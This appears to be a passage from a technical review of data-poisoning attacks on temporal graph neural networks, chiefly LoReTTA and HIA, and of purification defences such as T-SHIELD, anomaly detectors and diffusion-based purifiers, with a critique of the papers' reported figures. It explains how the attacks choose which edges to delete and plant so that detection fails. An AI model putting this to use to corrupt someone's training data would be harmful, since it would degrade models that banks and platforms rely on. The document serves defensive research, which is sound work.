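Unlike the attacks in the previous section, LoReTTA was tested against a purifier that learns how a network evolves. Pal and colleagues poisoned TGN's training data with LoReTTA, their attack on event-stream graphs, then applied T-SHIELD and other defences. On Wikipedia, the attack lowered TGN's MRR from 80.5 to between 54 and 67, depending on the variant. With T-SHIELD, MRR fell to about 10, even though the same defence had reversed most of the damage from T-SPEAR on this dataset. The paper's explanation for the further drop under LoReTTA is only partly convincing.

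### Less knowledge, more access

LoReTTA's attacker sees less of the data than T-SPEAR's but has more power to change it:

| | T-SPEAR | LoReTTA |
|---|---|---|
| Data the attacker sees | all | training part (first 70%) |
| Data the attacker changes | all | training part |
| Surrogate model | TGN | none |
| Edits | adds edges | removes edges and adds others |
| Limit per node | a cap on planted edges | number of edges stays the same |

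LoReTTA is restricted to training data and needs no knowledge of the validation or test period, which answers a common criticism. *MemFreezing* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that most attacks on TGNNs assume complete knowledge of the input graph, while a real attacker can at best know the nodes and edges that exist at the time of the attack.

LoReTTA needs write access to historical records because it deletes old interactions and inserts new ones with old timestamps. A fraudster with a handful of bank accounts can't do this. A more plausible attacker would be an insider with access to the database or someone who compiles a dataset that others download. The "low resource" in the attack's full name refers to computation. On the Wikipedia dataset, LoReTTA took about 6 minutes, while T-SPEAR took about 72, including the time to train its surrogate.

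### Choosing which edges to remove

LoReTTA first removes edges that seem important. Pal and colleagues tried 16 ways of choosing them and used five in the defence test. Two of the five score each edge from the degree or PageRank of its endpoints in a static graph that merges all interactions up to the time of that edge. LoReTTA then deletes the edges with the highest scores.

The other three use temporal PageRank to look for important moments. Ordinary PageRank rates a node by how often a random walker following the links would reach it. Temporal PageRank counts only walks that move forward in time. If A pays B on Monday and B pays C on Tuesday, the walk from A through B to C counts towards C's importance, but it would not count if B had paid C on the Sunday before. The walk also counts for less if B had many other dealings between the two payments.

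This gives a vector r(t) with the importance of every node at time t. The drift at that time is the distance between consecutive vectors:

δ(t) = d( r(t), r(t−1) )

Suppose three accounts have importances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If they change to 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, the cosine distance is only 0.004. If they change to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, it is 0.38. LoReTTA ranks all timestamps by drift and deletes edges at the highest-ranked ones until its budget runs out. The "cosine drift" variant measures drift by this distance, while "Jaccard drift" compares only the sets of most important nodes. Both are unrelated to the cosine and Jaccard filters used as defences. The last variant, temporal EdgeRank (TER), divides the importance of each node active at time t by the number of its outgoing edges and adds up the results.

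### Choosing what to put in their place

LoReTTA adds an adversarial edge for every edge it removes. It draws the new edge's timestamp from the distribution of genuine timestamps, as T-SPEAR does, then picks two nodes that were active around that time but had never interacted before in either direction.

The attack also keeps each node's number of edges the same. If it deletes customer A's purchase at shop X and customer B's purchase at shop Y, it could add fake purchases by A at Y and by B at X. Each customer still has one purchase and each shop still has one sale, so counting edges per node would not detect the change. When no valid pair is left, LoReTTA draws new timestamps and tries again.

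These constraints can conflict. In a test with a 400-second activity window, every planted edge joined recently active nodes, but the degrees differed from the originals early in the record, when few nodes were active. With an 1,800-second window, the degrees matched, but a small fraction of the planted edges broke the activity rule. The main experiments use T-SPEAR's window instead.

The ban on earlier interactions makes every planted edge a first contact, which a defender can use. If most genuine edits on Wikipedia come from users returning to pages they have edited before, a filter could ignore those edits and examine only first contacts. But it would still have to tell planted first contacts from genuine ones, and newcomers produce many genuine ones.

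### Damage without a defence

Here are TGN's MRR scores at p = 0.3. For a fair comparison, Pal and colleagues also restricted T-SPEAR's edits to the training data.

| Attack | Wikipedia | UCI | MOOC | Enron (emails) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 44.2 | 61.8 | 27.9 |
| T-SPEAR | 69.8 | 30.9 | 32.1 | 27.2 |
| LoReTTA, degree | 66.2 | 17.5 | 20.1 | 12.3 |
| LoReTTA, PageRank | 66.5 | 17.2 | 19.8 | 13.4 |
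| LoReTTA, cosine drift | 54.1 | 15.4 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| LoReTTA, Jaccard drift | 55.2 | 15.7 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| LoReTTA, TER | 67.5 | 15.5 | 30.7 | 19.0 |
| LoReTTA, random removal | 62.1 | 17.4 | 29.1 | 27.5 |

LoReTTA is clearly stronger than T-SPEAR here, but carefully choosing which edges to remove explains less of its advantage than the paper suggests. On UCI, random removal does nearly as much damage as any other variant. On Wikipedia, only two of the fourteen other applicable methods do more damage than random removal. The choice of edges matters more on MOOC and Enron, where removal by degree or PageRank is much more effective than random removal.

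Seeing more of the training data doesn't necessarily help the attacker either. On Wikipedia, the degree variant was weaker when the attacker could see 80% of the training data, leaving TGN at 67.1, than when it could see 20%, which left TGN at 60.8. Pal and colleagues suggest that edges between well-connected nodes are often redundant, and that deleting them may even remove noise. In one case on Wikipedia, the TER variant improved the model it attacked, raising TGAT's MRR from 57.0 to 61.5.

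The abstract gives an average degradation of 29.47% across four datasets and four models. This equals the mean of its four "up to" figures, which are 42.0% for MOOC, 31.5% for Wikipedia, 28.8% for UCI and 15.6% for Enron. Three of these match TGN's largest losses in MRR points, while the Wikipedia figure matches a relative loss, so the average seems to mix two units and cover only the most damaging cases. TGN's largest relative losses are 33% on Wikipedia, 56% on Enron, 65% on UCI and 68% on MOOC.

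#### Doubts about the clean baseline

The scores for unpoisoned data are also a problem. They match Lee and colleagues' to the first decimal for all four models on Wikipedia, for TGN and JODIE on MOOC, and for TGN on UCI, yet the scores under attack differ widely. With random planted edges, TGN scored 55.4 on MOOC in the earlier paper, which poisoned all parts of the data, and 31.9 in the later one, which poisoned only the training part. On UCI the scores were 42.5 and 30.9. It is odd that the smaller attack did so much more damage.

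One possible reason is that a model trained on a poisoned record performs badly when the data suddenly becomes clean in the test period. Another is that the clean scores come from the earlier paper and the attacked ones from a pipeline with different settings. The second explanation fits better with TGN's results on Enron, where deleting edges without replacing them gives far higher scores than the supposed clean baseline. If it is right, comparisons with the clean scores exaggerate or understate LoReTTA's damage. Comparisons between defended and undefended models are safer if both came from the same pipeline.

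### What the defences did

Pal and colleagues tested four defences with TGN on Wikipedia and UCI at p = 0.3. Their table of results leaves out the undefended scores under the same attacks, which appear in an appendix. Putting the two together shows what each defence contributed:

| Dataset | LoReTTA variant | No defence | SVD weights | Cosine filter | T-SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | degree | 66.2 | 41.0 | 27.6 | 10.3 |
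| Wikipedia | PageRank | 66.5 | 40.3 | 27.6 | 11.0 |
| Wikipedia | cosine drift | 54.1 | 46.0 | 17.9 | 9.6 |
| Wikipedia | Jaccard drift | 55.2 | 48.9 | 19.3 | 9.6 |
| Wikipedia | TER | 67.5 | 48.0 | 32.1 | 11.4 |
| UCI | degree | 17.5 | 34.0 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| UCI | PageRank | 17.2 | 34.4 | 7.7 | 5.6 |
| UCI | cosine drift | 15.4 | 34.3 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| UCI | Jaccard drift | 15.7 | 33.7 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
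| UCI | TER | 15.5 | 34.5 | 7.4 | 6.0 |

On the Wikipedia dataset, T-SHIELD was worse than no defence in every case. The attack alone lowered performance by 13 to 26 points, and T-SHIELD lowered it by another 44 to 56. The version without the smoothness loss did about equally badly, scoring 9.1 to 11.3, so the edge filter must have caused the further drop.

A model that ranks one true edge and 100 false ones at random has an expected MRR of 5.1. If this experiment used the same number of false edges as Lee and colleagues' did, TGN with T-SHIELD was close to chance at predicting who would message whom in UCI.

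SVD is the exception on UCI, where it roughly doubled TGN's score and recovered more than half of the points lost to the attack. The paper mentions only that none of the defences restored the clean score, which is true but omits the one success. SVD lowers the weight of edges instead of deleting them. LoReTTA's planted pairs have no earlier interactions, so many of them are probably isolated entries to which the low-rank approximation assigns little weight. On Wikipedia, SVD lowered TGN's score by 6 to 26 points, and it had also lowered the score there under Lee and colleagues' attacks.

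Pal and colleagues say the two filters failed because the planted edges are hard to find. A filter that can't recognise them deletes genuine edges by mistake, which makes the model worse. Knowing how hard the planted edges are to find by other means helps in judging this explanation.

### Four anomaly detectors

The team ran four unsupervised detectors for edge streams on the poisoned data:

- **MIDAS** counts interactions and flags those that belong to a sudden burst, when the current count is far above the past average.
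- **F-FADE** estimates how often pairs of nodes should interact by factorising past frequencies, and flags interactions that depart from the estimate.
- **AnoEdge-G** and **AnoEdge-L** keep a compact matrix of edge counts and flag edges that fall into an unusually dense block. G searches for dense blocks in the whole matrix, L around the edge's own position.

LoReTTA is hard for a burst detector to catch because it adds edges between pairs of nodes that have not interacted before and leaves the number of edges per node unchanged.

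The table shows the range over the five variants of the attack. "Area" means the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises a detector's performance at all thresholds. A perfect detector has an area of 1.

| Detector | Wikipedia: precision | Recall | Area | UCI: precision | Recall | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIDAS | 0.26–0.37 | 0.52–0.73 | 0.32–0.50 | 0.48–0.63 | 0.29–0.62 | 0.37–0.72 |
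| F-FADE | 1.00 | 0.15–0.30 | 0.34–0.44 | 0.26–0.98 | 0.44–1.00 | 0.19–0.56 |
| AnoEdge-L | 0.46–0.50 | 0.31–0.46 | 0.40–0.49 | 0.28–0.52 | 0.26–0.51 | 0.24–0.46 |
| AnoEdge-G | 0.29–0.46 | 0.55–0.75 | 0.34–0.58 | 0.32–0.65 | 0.44–0.84 | 0.31–0.83 |

A purifier can be useful without high recall, so Pal and colleagues overstate their case when they conclude that LoReTTA is "practically undetectable in realistic deployment scenarios". No detector exceeds 0.7 in both precision and recall, but on Wikipedia F-FADE finds 15% to 30% of the planted edges with a precision that rounds to 1.00. Given the size of the training data, it flags at most about 50 genuine edits. Deleting the flagged edges would therefore remove part of the attack while losing very few genuine edits, whereas a filter with high recall and low precision risks the kind of harm described above.

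For each variant on UCI, at least one detector does fairly well. F-FADE catches 44% of the planted edges under the degree variant with a precision of 0.98, and its results under PageRank are nearly the same. AnoEdge-G has AUCs of 0.80 and 0.83 under cosine and Jaccard drift, and MIDAS has an AUC of 0.72 under TER. But no single detector works against all five variants (F-FADE's AUC is only 0.19 under TER), and a defender wouldn't know which variant to expect.

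AnoEdge-G's result for Jaccard drift also shows a limit of the 0.7 criterion, which uses only one threshold per detector. At that threshold, precision is 0.65 and recall is 0.84. For the area under the precision-recall curve to reach 0.83, precision must average at least 0.85 over the stricter thresholds, which catch fewer planted edges. A defender who wants to keep genuine edges would choose one of these stricter thresholds.

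The appendix treats areas around 0.5 as evidence that the detectors fail, but 0.5 is the chance level for AUROC, a different measure. A detector that ranks edges at random has an area equal to the share of edges that were planted, which here is at most 0.3.

The detector results are too favourable in one respect. Pal and colleagues chose each threshold by Youden's method, which maximises recall minus the share of genuine edges flagged. Both quantities require labels for the planted edges, which a real defender doesn't have. The experiments also test only detection, so they don't show whether deleting F-FADE's flagged edges before training would restore TGN's performance.

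### The disputed 30%

To support their explanation, Pal and colleagues report that only about 30% of the edges the filters deleted were adversarial. The main text clearly presents this figure as precision, but the table behind it uses the label "average % of adversarial edges removed", which could also mean recall. If so, the figure does not show how many genuine edges the filters deleted and can't support the explanation.

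If the figure is precision, T-SHIELD's ranges from 30.8% to 33.5% on Wikipedia and from 28.8% to 41.7% on UCI. Whether that is good depends on the share of training edges that were planted, because random deletion would be expected to achieve a precision equal to that share. The paper is ambiguous about the share. Its formal constraint limits removed and inserted edges together to 30% of the total. That allows 15% of each, and since every planted edge replaces a genuine one, 15% of the edges in the poisoned record would be planted. However, the description of the method applies the whole budget to removals and then plants one edge for each, which makes the planted share 30%. In that case, the filters did little better on Wikipedia than random deletion.

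The detector results put an upper limit on the share of edges that were planted. Flagging every edge gives a Youden score of zero, so the best threshold must score at least zero, which means its precision is at least the planted share. The lowest precision in the results is 0.26, for MIDAS on Wikipedia and for F-FADE on UCI, so at most about 26% of the edges the detectors scored were planted.

F-FADE's areas on Wikipedia allow a closer estimate of the share of planted edges. If F-FADE ranks all the edges it doesn't flag in random order, its reported recall would give areas of 0.33 to 0.47 with 15% of the edges planted, and 0.47 to 0.59 with 30%. The reported areas are 0.34 to 0.44, which fits 15% much better. This evidence is indirect, and a mixture of clean and poisoned periods in the detector test could also have lowered the share. Anyone should be able to check the count directly using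 the team's public code.

If 15% of the edges were planted, T-SHIELD's precision of about 31% was twice what random deletion would achieve. Its filter could therefore distinguish planted edges from genuine ones to some extent, but far less well than under T-SPEAR, where its precision on Wikipedia was roughly 71%.

### Whether lost genuine edges explain a score of 10

When the filter deletes a genuine edge, TGN loses a training example. If the model also leaves the edge out of its history, the memories of both endpoints miss an update. Suppose a Wikipedia editor moves from articles on chemistry to articles on medicine, and the filter deletes the first few medical edits because they look unlikely. The editor's memory still reflects chemistry, so the next medical edit looks unlikely too, and the filter may delete it on a later pass with a higher threshold. The model is left with the most predictable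 edges to train on, but the test also includes less predictable ones.

LoReTTA may make this spiral more likely than T-SPEAR does. T-SPEAR leaves every genuine edge in the record, while LoReTTA removes a sizeable share of them before T-SHIELD starts. The remaining genuine edges have less history to support them, so their scores should be lower. Wikipedia's final threshold is 0.9, so even a small drop can matter. For example, a genuine edit whose score fell from 0.92 to 0.85 would be removed.

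The potential benefit is also smaller, because a filter can delete planted edges but can't restore the ones LoReTTA removed. On Wikipedia, deleting edges without replacing them often hurts TGN more than the complete attack does. Pal and colleagues attribute this to the planted edges, which link otherwise separate topics and may help the model generalise. If so, even a filter that deleted exactly the planted edges could lower the score.

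Filtering could therefore plausibly do some harm, but a precision of 30% does not by itself explain a fall to 10. The harm depends on how many edges the filter deleted, which the paper doesn't report. The maximum depends on the share of edges that were planted. If 15 of 100 training edges are planted, a filter with 31% precision can delete at most 48, made up of all 15 planted edges and 33 genuine ones. TGN would then train on the remaining 52 genuine edges. Losing so many edges would certainly hurt, but it seems unlikely to bring the model down to 10. If 30 of the 100 edges were planted, the same precision would allow up to 97 deletions, and that many could easily explain a collapse.

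T-SHIELD's earlier results also suggest that precision is not the full explanation. Under T-SPEAR on UCI, also at p = 0.3, its precision was roughly estimated at 31%, practically the same as under LoReTTA, yet it scored 45.4, almost four points above undefended TGN.

#### The settings of the filters

Badly chosen thresholds could explain a collapse more directly. T-SHIELD's thresholds need tuning for each dataset. Pal and colleagues list their models' learning rate, batch size and other settings but give no thresholds for T-SHIELD or the cosine filter. If they ran T-SHIELD on UCI with the values for Wikipedia, for instance, it would have deleted far more edges than its designers intended.

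The results fit this suspicion. Both methods that delete edges below a threshold collapse, while SVD, which has no such threshold, does not. The cosine filter barely changed TGN's score on Wikipedia under T-SPEAR, but here it lowers the score by about 35 points or more. T-SHIELD's scores also hardly depend on the attack. Undefended TGN's scores on Wikipedia range over 13 points across the five variants, but with T-SHIELD the range is less than 2. That would be expected if the defence, or the way the team ran it, almost entirely determined the scores.

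It is also unlikely that anyone retuned the thresholds properly for this attack. With both thresholds at zero, T-SHIELD deletes nothing, and if its smoothness loss is also removed, it is identical to undefended TGN. A search that tested such low thresholds on a clean, unfiltered validation set should have found a setting that scored at least in the fifties on Wikipedia. However, filtered validation sets are biased towards high thresholds, which could have misled the search.

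Two more T-SHIELD runs would separate the possible causes. One would use unpoisoned data in the same pipeline, a result neither paper reports. The other would test T-SHIELD against T-SPEAR, with edits only in the training data. If T-SHIELD again scored in the seventies on Wikipedia, the implementation would be sound, and LoReTTA would have exposed a real weakness of the method. If it scored near 10 in either run, LoReTTA would have little to do with the collapse. For now, the result comes from one team's implementation, without either control.

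A defender can avoid a loss this large without knowing its cause. LoReTTA does not alter the validation period, so a bank with a few weeks of trusted recent transactions could train its model with and without the filter and compare the two versions on all of those transactions. A gap as large as 10 versus 60 would be obvious, and the bank could turn off the filter before using the model.

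## Deleted edges and attempts to restore them

When an edge is deleted, a filter has nothing left to score. The record shows only two unlinked nodes, and almost every pair of nodes in a network is unlinked.

### How many absent pairs compete with one deleted edge

A network of 1,000 nodes has 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible pairs. If 5,000 of these have an edge and an attacker deletes 500, the defender sees 4,500 edges and 495,000 pairs without an edge, and one in 990 of those pairs had its edge deleted. If the attacker had planted 500 edges instead, the defender would have 5,500 edges to check, and one in eleven would be planted.

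On this network, a model that flags 90% of the deleted edges and only 1% of the pairs that never had an edge would restore 450 genuine edges and add 4,945 false ones, a precision of 8%. For at least half of its additions to be correct, it could flag no more than 0.09% of those pairs.

To restore a deleted interaction in an event stream, the defender also needs to know when it took place. The Wikipedia dataset covers 8,227 users and 1,000 pages over a month, which makes about 255 million combinations of user, page and day. If an attacker deletes 30% of the edits, there are about 5,400 combinations for each deleted edit. A restored edit would also need values for its 172 features. A deletion may also be hard to notice because other interactions still link the pair. If a tenant has paid rent twelve times and the attacker deletes one payment, the other eleven still link tenant and landlord.

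Evidence outside the graph sometimes reveals a deleted edge. A deleted bank transfer leaves two account balances that no longer match the remaining entries, and a deleted email may survive in the recipient's mailbox. Where such records exist, comparing them with the log is far more reliable than any prediction. The methods below are for defenders who have only the graph.

### An attack that deletes likely edges and plants unlikely ones

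Jeon and colleagues' High Impact Attack (HIA), from *Leveraging Vulnerabilities in Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Strategic High-Impact Assaults*, both deletes edges and plants fake ones. The attacker sees the clean training data but knows only that the victim model predicts links. As in T-SPEAR, the surrogate is a TGN. It scores each possible edge and assigns each node an importance value.

HIA concentrates its edits on a small set of nodes, which it ranks by

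Impact(v) = 0.5 · growth + 0.3 · betweenness + 0.2 · community degree

Growth is the rate at which v has recently gained edges. Betweenness counts the shortest paths between other nodes that run through v, so it is high for a node that connects separate parts of the network. Community degree is the number of edges v has within its own cluster. The equation adds the three without putting them on a common scale. Since betweenness can run into the thousands while a node gains a few edges a week, the weights may not reflect how much each term affects the ranking.

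Around these nodes, the attack follows two rules:

- Delete an existing edge if its score is above the 85th percentile of all existing edges and at least one endpoint is important.
- Plant an edge between two unlinked nodes if its score is below the 10th percentile of a large random sample of unlinked pairs.

Deletions and additions together must stay within the perturbation rate, which is 0.3 in the main experiments. Unlike T-SPEAR, HIA has no limits on timing or recent activity, but Jeon and colleagues report that, by their own measure, it changes Wikipedia's structure less.

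These are the MRR scores they give for TGN:

| Dataset | Clean | T-SPEAR | HIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 80.5 | 60.0 | 46.3 |
| Reddit | 72.6 | 51.3 | 49.5 |
| MOOC | 61.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| LastFM | 26.7 | 23.1 | 18.6 |
| Bitcoin | 29.3 | 24.3 | 20.1 |

HIA lowers MRR by an average of 35.55% in relative terms over all twenty combinations of dataset and model. The largest fall is 65%, for JODIE on Wikipedia. The abstract incorrectly describes the 35.55% average as a maximum ("up to").

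The comparison with T-SPEAR is less reliable. HIA poisons only the training data, whereas Lee and colleagues let T-SPEAR also poison the validation and test data. Yet several of the T-SPEAR scores in the HIA paper, including 60.0 for TGN and 33.8 for JODIE on Wikipedia, are identical to Lee and colleagues' results. When Pal and colleagues reran T-SPEAR on the training data alone, the two models scored 69.8 and 51.2. If Jeon's team took its figures from Lee and colleagues, it compared attacks with different access to the data. There also seems to be a mix-up between datasets. The HIA paper's scores for JODIE on Reddit (37.4 clean, 23.8 with random edges, 22.8 under T-SPEAR) match exactly those that Lee and colleagues published for JODIE on MOOC.

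#### What deletion contributes

The ablation, on Wikipedia with TGN, doesn't depend on those borrowed scores:

| Version of HIA | MRR |
|---|---|
| Deletion and planting | 46.31 |
| Deletion only | 50.88 |
| Planting only | 52.45 |
| Both, without community detection | 50.12 |
| Both, with random target nodes | 55.93 |
| Both, with target nodes chosen by degree | 63.39 |

Deletion alone takes 29.6 points off TGN's 80.5, slightly more than planting alone does. It may also need fewer edits. If the deletion-only version still deletes only edges that score above the 85th percentile, it can remove at most 15% of the training edges, which is half of a 30% budget. The paper doesn't report how many edits each version made.

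Losing the most predictable edges does so much damage because TGN learns from them what normal activity looks like. This is a little surprising, since those edges should be the most redundant. The choice of target nodes also matters, at least on Wikipedia, where choosing them at random weakens the attack by almost ten points. On LastFM, however, choosing targets by degree did more damage (16.2) than choosing them by impact score (18.6), contrary to the claim that the score works best everywhere.

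Jeon's team tested no defence against HIA and names this as a next step, but the ablation gives a rough idea of what filtering could achieve. A filter that removed every planted edge and no genuine one would raise TGN's score from 46.31 to about 50.88, recovering 13% of the loss, if the full attack deletes as many edges as the deletion-only version. The recovery would be larger if the full attack uses part of its deletion budget for planting.

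A real filter would do worse than that. T-SHIELD would probably find many of HIA's planted edges, because they have low scores. But it would also drop genuine low-scoring edges after the attacker has already deleted many high-scoring ones, leaving the model with fewer genuine examples at both ends of the range.

### Deletion alone in LoReTTA's experiments

Pal and colleagues also tested deletion alone as a baseline for LoReTTA, which replaces each edge it removes. On Wikipedia, three deletion methods reduced TGN's score to 49.0, 50.5 and 53.0, while the five main variants of LoReTTA reduced it to between 54.1 and 67.5. Two teams have therefore found that deletion alone lowers TGN's score to about 50 on this dataset.

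Pal and colleagues hypothesise that planted edges between topics undo some of the damage from deletions, based on how people edit Wikipedia. Most users stay within a field, such as nuclear physics or fashion, and deleting edits inside a field destroys the local patterns the model relies on. The deletion baselines also obey only the limit on the number of changes to the graph, so they can disrupt it more.

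One simpler explanation is that, under LoReTTA's formal budget, the complete attack deletes 15% of the edges, while the baselines delete 30%. Another is that the baselines choose different edges. LoReTTA's degree variant removes edges between well-connected nodes, but the baseline of the same name removes edges between nodes with few connections.

Random deletion avoids the second problem because the selection rule is the same with and without replacement. On Wikipedia, the results are mixed. JODIE scores 40.1 when the attacker only deletes edges and 24.2 when the attacker also plants replacements, so the planted edges add to the damage. DySAT scores 41.6 without replacements and 48.1 with them, so there the planted edges seem to reduce the damage. On UCI, TGN scores 21.8 without replacements and 17.4 with them. HIA's ablation is also evidence against a general benefit from planted edges,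 because adding them to the deletions made TGN worse on the dataset that the hypothesis is about.

On datasets other than Wikipedia, deletion alone is usually the weaker attack. TGN scores 29.7 on UCI and 32.1 on MOOC after edges between poorly connected nodes are deleted, compared with 17.5 and 20.1 under LoReTTA's degree variant. The Enron results are inconclusive because the clean baseline on that dataset is doubtful.

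### What a link predictor could put back

The obvious way to look for missing edges is to run a filter in reverse, by training a link predictor, scoring pairs that have no edge at time t, and adding those with the highest scores. This can work when an attacker deletes only part of a pattern. For example, if a tenant pays rent on the first of each month and the payments for May and August are missing, the year's other ten payments make the gaps easy to see.

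An attacker who follows HIA's deletion rule would leave far fewer payments to a new landlord. A predictor gives the first payment a low score because nothing earlier in the record points to it, and gives later payments higher scores as they become regular. The rule targets those later payments, so only one transfer remains. It looks like a one-off, and a strict filter might delete it too.

The deletions also damage the predictor, because TGN's memories lack the updates from the deleted payments. The training data also contain fewer edges of the kind the attacker removed, so the model gives such edges lower scores everywhere. Direct mislabelling is a smaller problem because, with 1,000 pages to choose from, a particular deleted edit will rarely be among the random negative examples.

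A defender with a trusted older copy of the data could use it to train the predictor on normal edges, but the predictor would still have to compute current embeddings from the damaged history.

Even a predictor trained on clean data is much less precise than this task requires. TGN's top-ten rate of 91.3% on clean Wikipedia data comes from a test with only 100 false candidates per edit. An edit ranked tenth in that test has nine false candidates above it, which corresponds to about 90 pages when all 1,000 are ranked. The test also supplies the user and the time, which a defender looking for deleted edits does not have.

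False restorations do lasting harm, because a model that rated the false edges likely will also keep them when the filter runs again. Restoring a genuine edge may do little to improve the predictor if it can already infer that edge from the rest of the record. It helps more with tasks that need a complete record, such as totalling a customer's spending.

### Diffusion models that rebuild static graphs

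Diffusion models, better known for generating images, learn to reverse a process that gradually destroys data with noise. On a graph, the noise changes edges, and a neural network learns to rebuild the structure step by step. Of two recent purifiers that use diffusion, one is designed in a way that rules out restoring deleted edges, although the method seems suited to that task.

#### GDDM

*Graph Defense Diffusion Model* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trains its model, GDDM, on a clean static graph. The noise only removes edges. If each step removes a tenth of the remaining edges, 35% are left after ten steps and 0.5% after fifty. The network learns to reverse this process, going from an empty graph to a full one.

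To purify an attacked graph, GDDM starts with no edges (or, if the attack targets particular nodes, removes only the edges of those nodes) and repeats the following:

1. Choose the nodes that should gain edges. The chance for node i is 1 − (1 − r)^(dᵢ − cᵢ), where dᵢ is its number of edges in the attacked graph, cᵢ the number it has so far and r a rate that depends on the step. At r = 0.2, a node that is five edges short has a 67% chance, and a node that is one edge short has a 20% chance.
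2. Let the network propose edges between the chosen nodes.
3. Keep only the proposed edges that also exist in the attacked graph.

A final check removes edges between nodes with very different features if at least one of them has few neighbours.

The third operation multiplies the two adjacency matrices entry by entry:

A(t) ← A′ ⊙ A(t)

where A′ is the attacked graph. If the attacker deleted the edge between two papers, its entry in A′ is 0 and the product is always 0, whatever the network proposes. Suppose a paper had links to B, C and D, and the attacker deleted D and planted E. GDDM can return any combination of B, C and E, but never D. For all its machinery, it is a filter. It also takes each node's target number of edges from the attacked graph, so a node that has lost edges gets a target that is too low.

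The method also depends on this limit. When He and colleagues left out the third operation, accuracy on the citation network Cora was 32.49% at every attack strength from 5% to 25%, compared with 78.7% to 69.8% for the complete method. The neural network's input is mainly the number of edges each node has, which is enough to generate a plausible citation network but not to determine which papers cited each other.

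As a filter, GDDM does well. The table shows classification accuracy for chosen nodes under Nettack, with five edits per node:

| Dataset | No defence, clean | No defence, attacked | GDDM, clean | GDDM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.5% | 57.6% | 82.0% | 78.7% |
| Citeseer | 83.1% | 43.3% | 83.0% | 81.5% |
| Pubmed | 89.1% | 65.8% | 89.1% | 86.9% |

The results show almost no loss when there is no attack. Nettack can delete edges as well as add them, but the results don't separate deletions from additions. He and colleagues say their goal is to remove as many planted edges as possible.

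A defender against poisoning has no clean graph on which to train GDDM, but might be able to train it on a trusted network of the same kind, since the Pubmed result came from a model trained on Cora. The trusted network has to be similar to the attacked one. A model trained on QM9, whose nodes have a very different distribution of edge counts, reached only 69.7% on Pubmed.

#### DiffSP

The other purifier, DiffSP, can in principle restore a deleted edge, because it can connect nodes that are unconnected in the attacked graph. *Robust Graph Learning Against Adversarial Evasion Attacks via Prior-Free Diffusion-Based Structure Purification* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a defence for a trained classifier against changes to its input. DiffSP too trains on clean static graphs. Its noise both removes and adds edges, at the graph's usual density, so the model learns to correct both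 kinds of error.

Rebuilding everything would destroy a lot of correct structure, so DiffSP applies more noise where it suspects an attack. It measures suspicion by local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which it estimates for each node from the distances r₁ to r_k to its k nearest neighbours in the classifier's last hidden layer:

LID = −[ (1/k) Σⱼ log(rⱼ / r_k) ]⁻¹

A node whose nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 has a local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) of about 1.7, while one with neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 has an LID of about 8.5. The second node has no close neighbours and several at nearly the same distance, which Luo and colleagues take as a sign that an attack has pushed it away from the normal data. A pair's suspicion score is the product of its two nodes' LIDs, and pairs with higher scores go through more steps of noise and rebuilding.

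This product is also defined for pairs of nodes with no edge between them. If deleting an edge makes both of its endpoints look abnormal, DiffSP will purify that pair more heavily. It will do the same to every other pair of suspicious nodes, and nearly all of those pairs should stay unconnected.

A second mechanism in DiffSP works against restoring deleted edges. Diffusion involves random sampling, so the rebuilt graph might be plausible but wrong. DiffSP therefore steers each step towards the attacked graph, assuming that an attack changes only a small part of it. But the attacked graph lacks the deleted edges, so this steering tends to leave them out. Luo and colleagues found that too much steering brings the attacker's changes back, and too little makes the results less stable.

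They tested nine attacks but didn't measure how many deleted edges DiffSP restores. The most relevant attack is DICE, short for "delete internally, connect externally", which removes edges within a class and adds edges between classes. These are the accuracy figures under DICE:

| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | DiffSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 69.6% | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| CiteSeer | 57.5% | 65.3% | 65.4% |
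| PolBlogs | 76.5% | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Photo | 84.6% | 87.2% | 83.5% |

DiffSP helps on three of the four datasets and slightly harms performance on Photo. Adversarial training, which does not change the graph, does about as well on those three and better on Photo. These results therefore give no evidence that restored edges account for the gains. Luo and colleagues say that DiffSP is less effective against DICE and random changes than against stronger attacks, and they suggest that many of the added edges are too plausible to stand out.

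Considering node pairs that have no edge also takes a lot of memory and time. Pubmed has 44,324 edges but about 194 million possible node pairs, and DiffSP ran out of memory on it in He and colleagues' comparison. On Cora, DiffSP took 23.6 seconds for each pass over the training data, and GDDM took 2.5 seconds.

### An auto-encoder purifier

A graph auto-encoder compresses each node's surroundings into a vector and scores every pair of nodes from their two vectors. A pair with no edge can get a high score, so the model can propose new edges as well as reject existing ones. GPR-GAE, which *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* applies repeatedly to purify static graphs, is one such auto-encoder. It combines information from near and distant neighbours through several filters based on a generalised form of PageRank.

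GPR-GAE's convergence proof requires a model that leaves clean graphs unchanged and repairs damaged ones, but these requirements can conflict when edges are deleted. Suppose two clean networks, G₁ and G₂, are equally plausible and differ only in one edge, which G₂ lacks. If an attacker deletes that edge from G₁, the result is identical to G₂, so no model can both repair G₁ and leave a clean G₂ unchanged. The same conflict arises when an attacker adds a plausible edge, but it is more common with deletions because a network with one edge fewer nearly always looks normal.

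A model can restore deleted edges if it has detailed information about the particular network, for example from an earlier clean copy. Such a copy is realistic for a static citation network that an attacker alters after training. In a dynamic network, the copy soon goes out of date, and an edge may be missing because the relationship has ended.

### Estimating missing structure in dynamic graphs

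*Entangled No More* (2026) directly addresses missing structure in dynamic graphs. It argues that current models fail because changes across the network and changes over time are tangled together. Its framework, DeR-Mamba, separates them and is designed to estimate missing structure, filter useful information from corrupted data, and track changes over time so that old errors don't accumulate. Neither T-SHIELD nor TiGer estimates missing structure.

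According to its lay summary, DeR-Mamba stays accurate with heavily corrupted data and under intentional attacks. The summary describes the missing structure as incomplete information and doesn't mention edges that an attacker chose to delete. Accuracy after an attack wouldn't show that the estimated edges are correct, because a model can predict well by relying less on the damaged parts of the graph.

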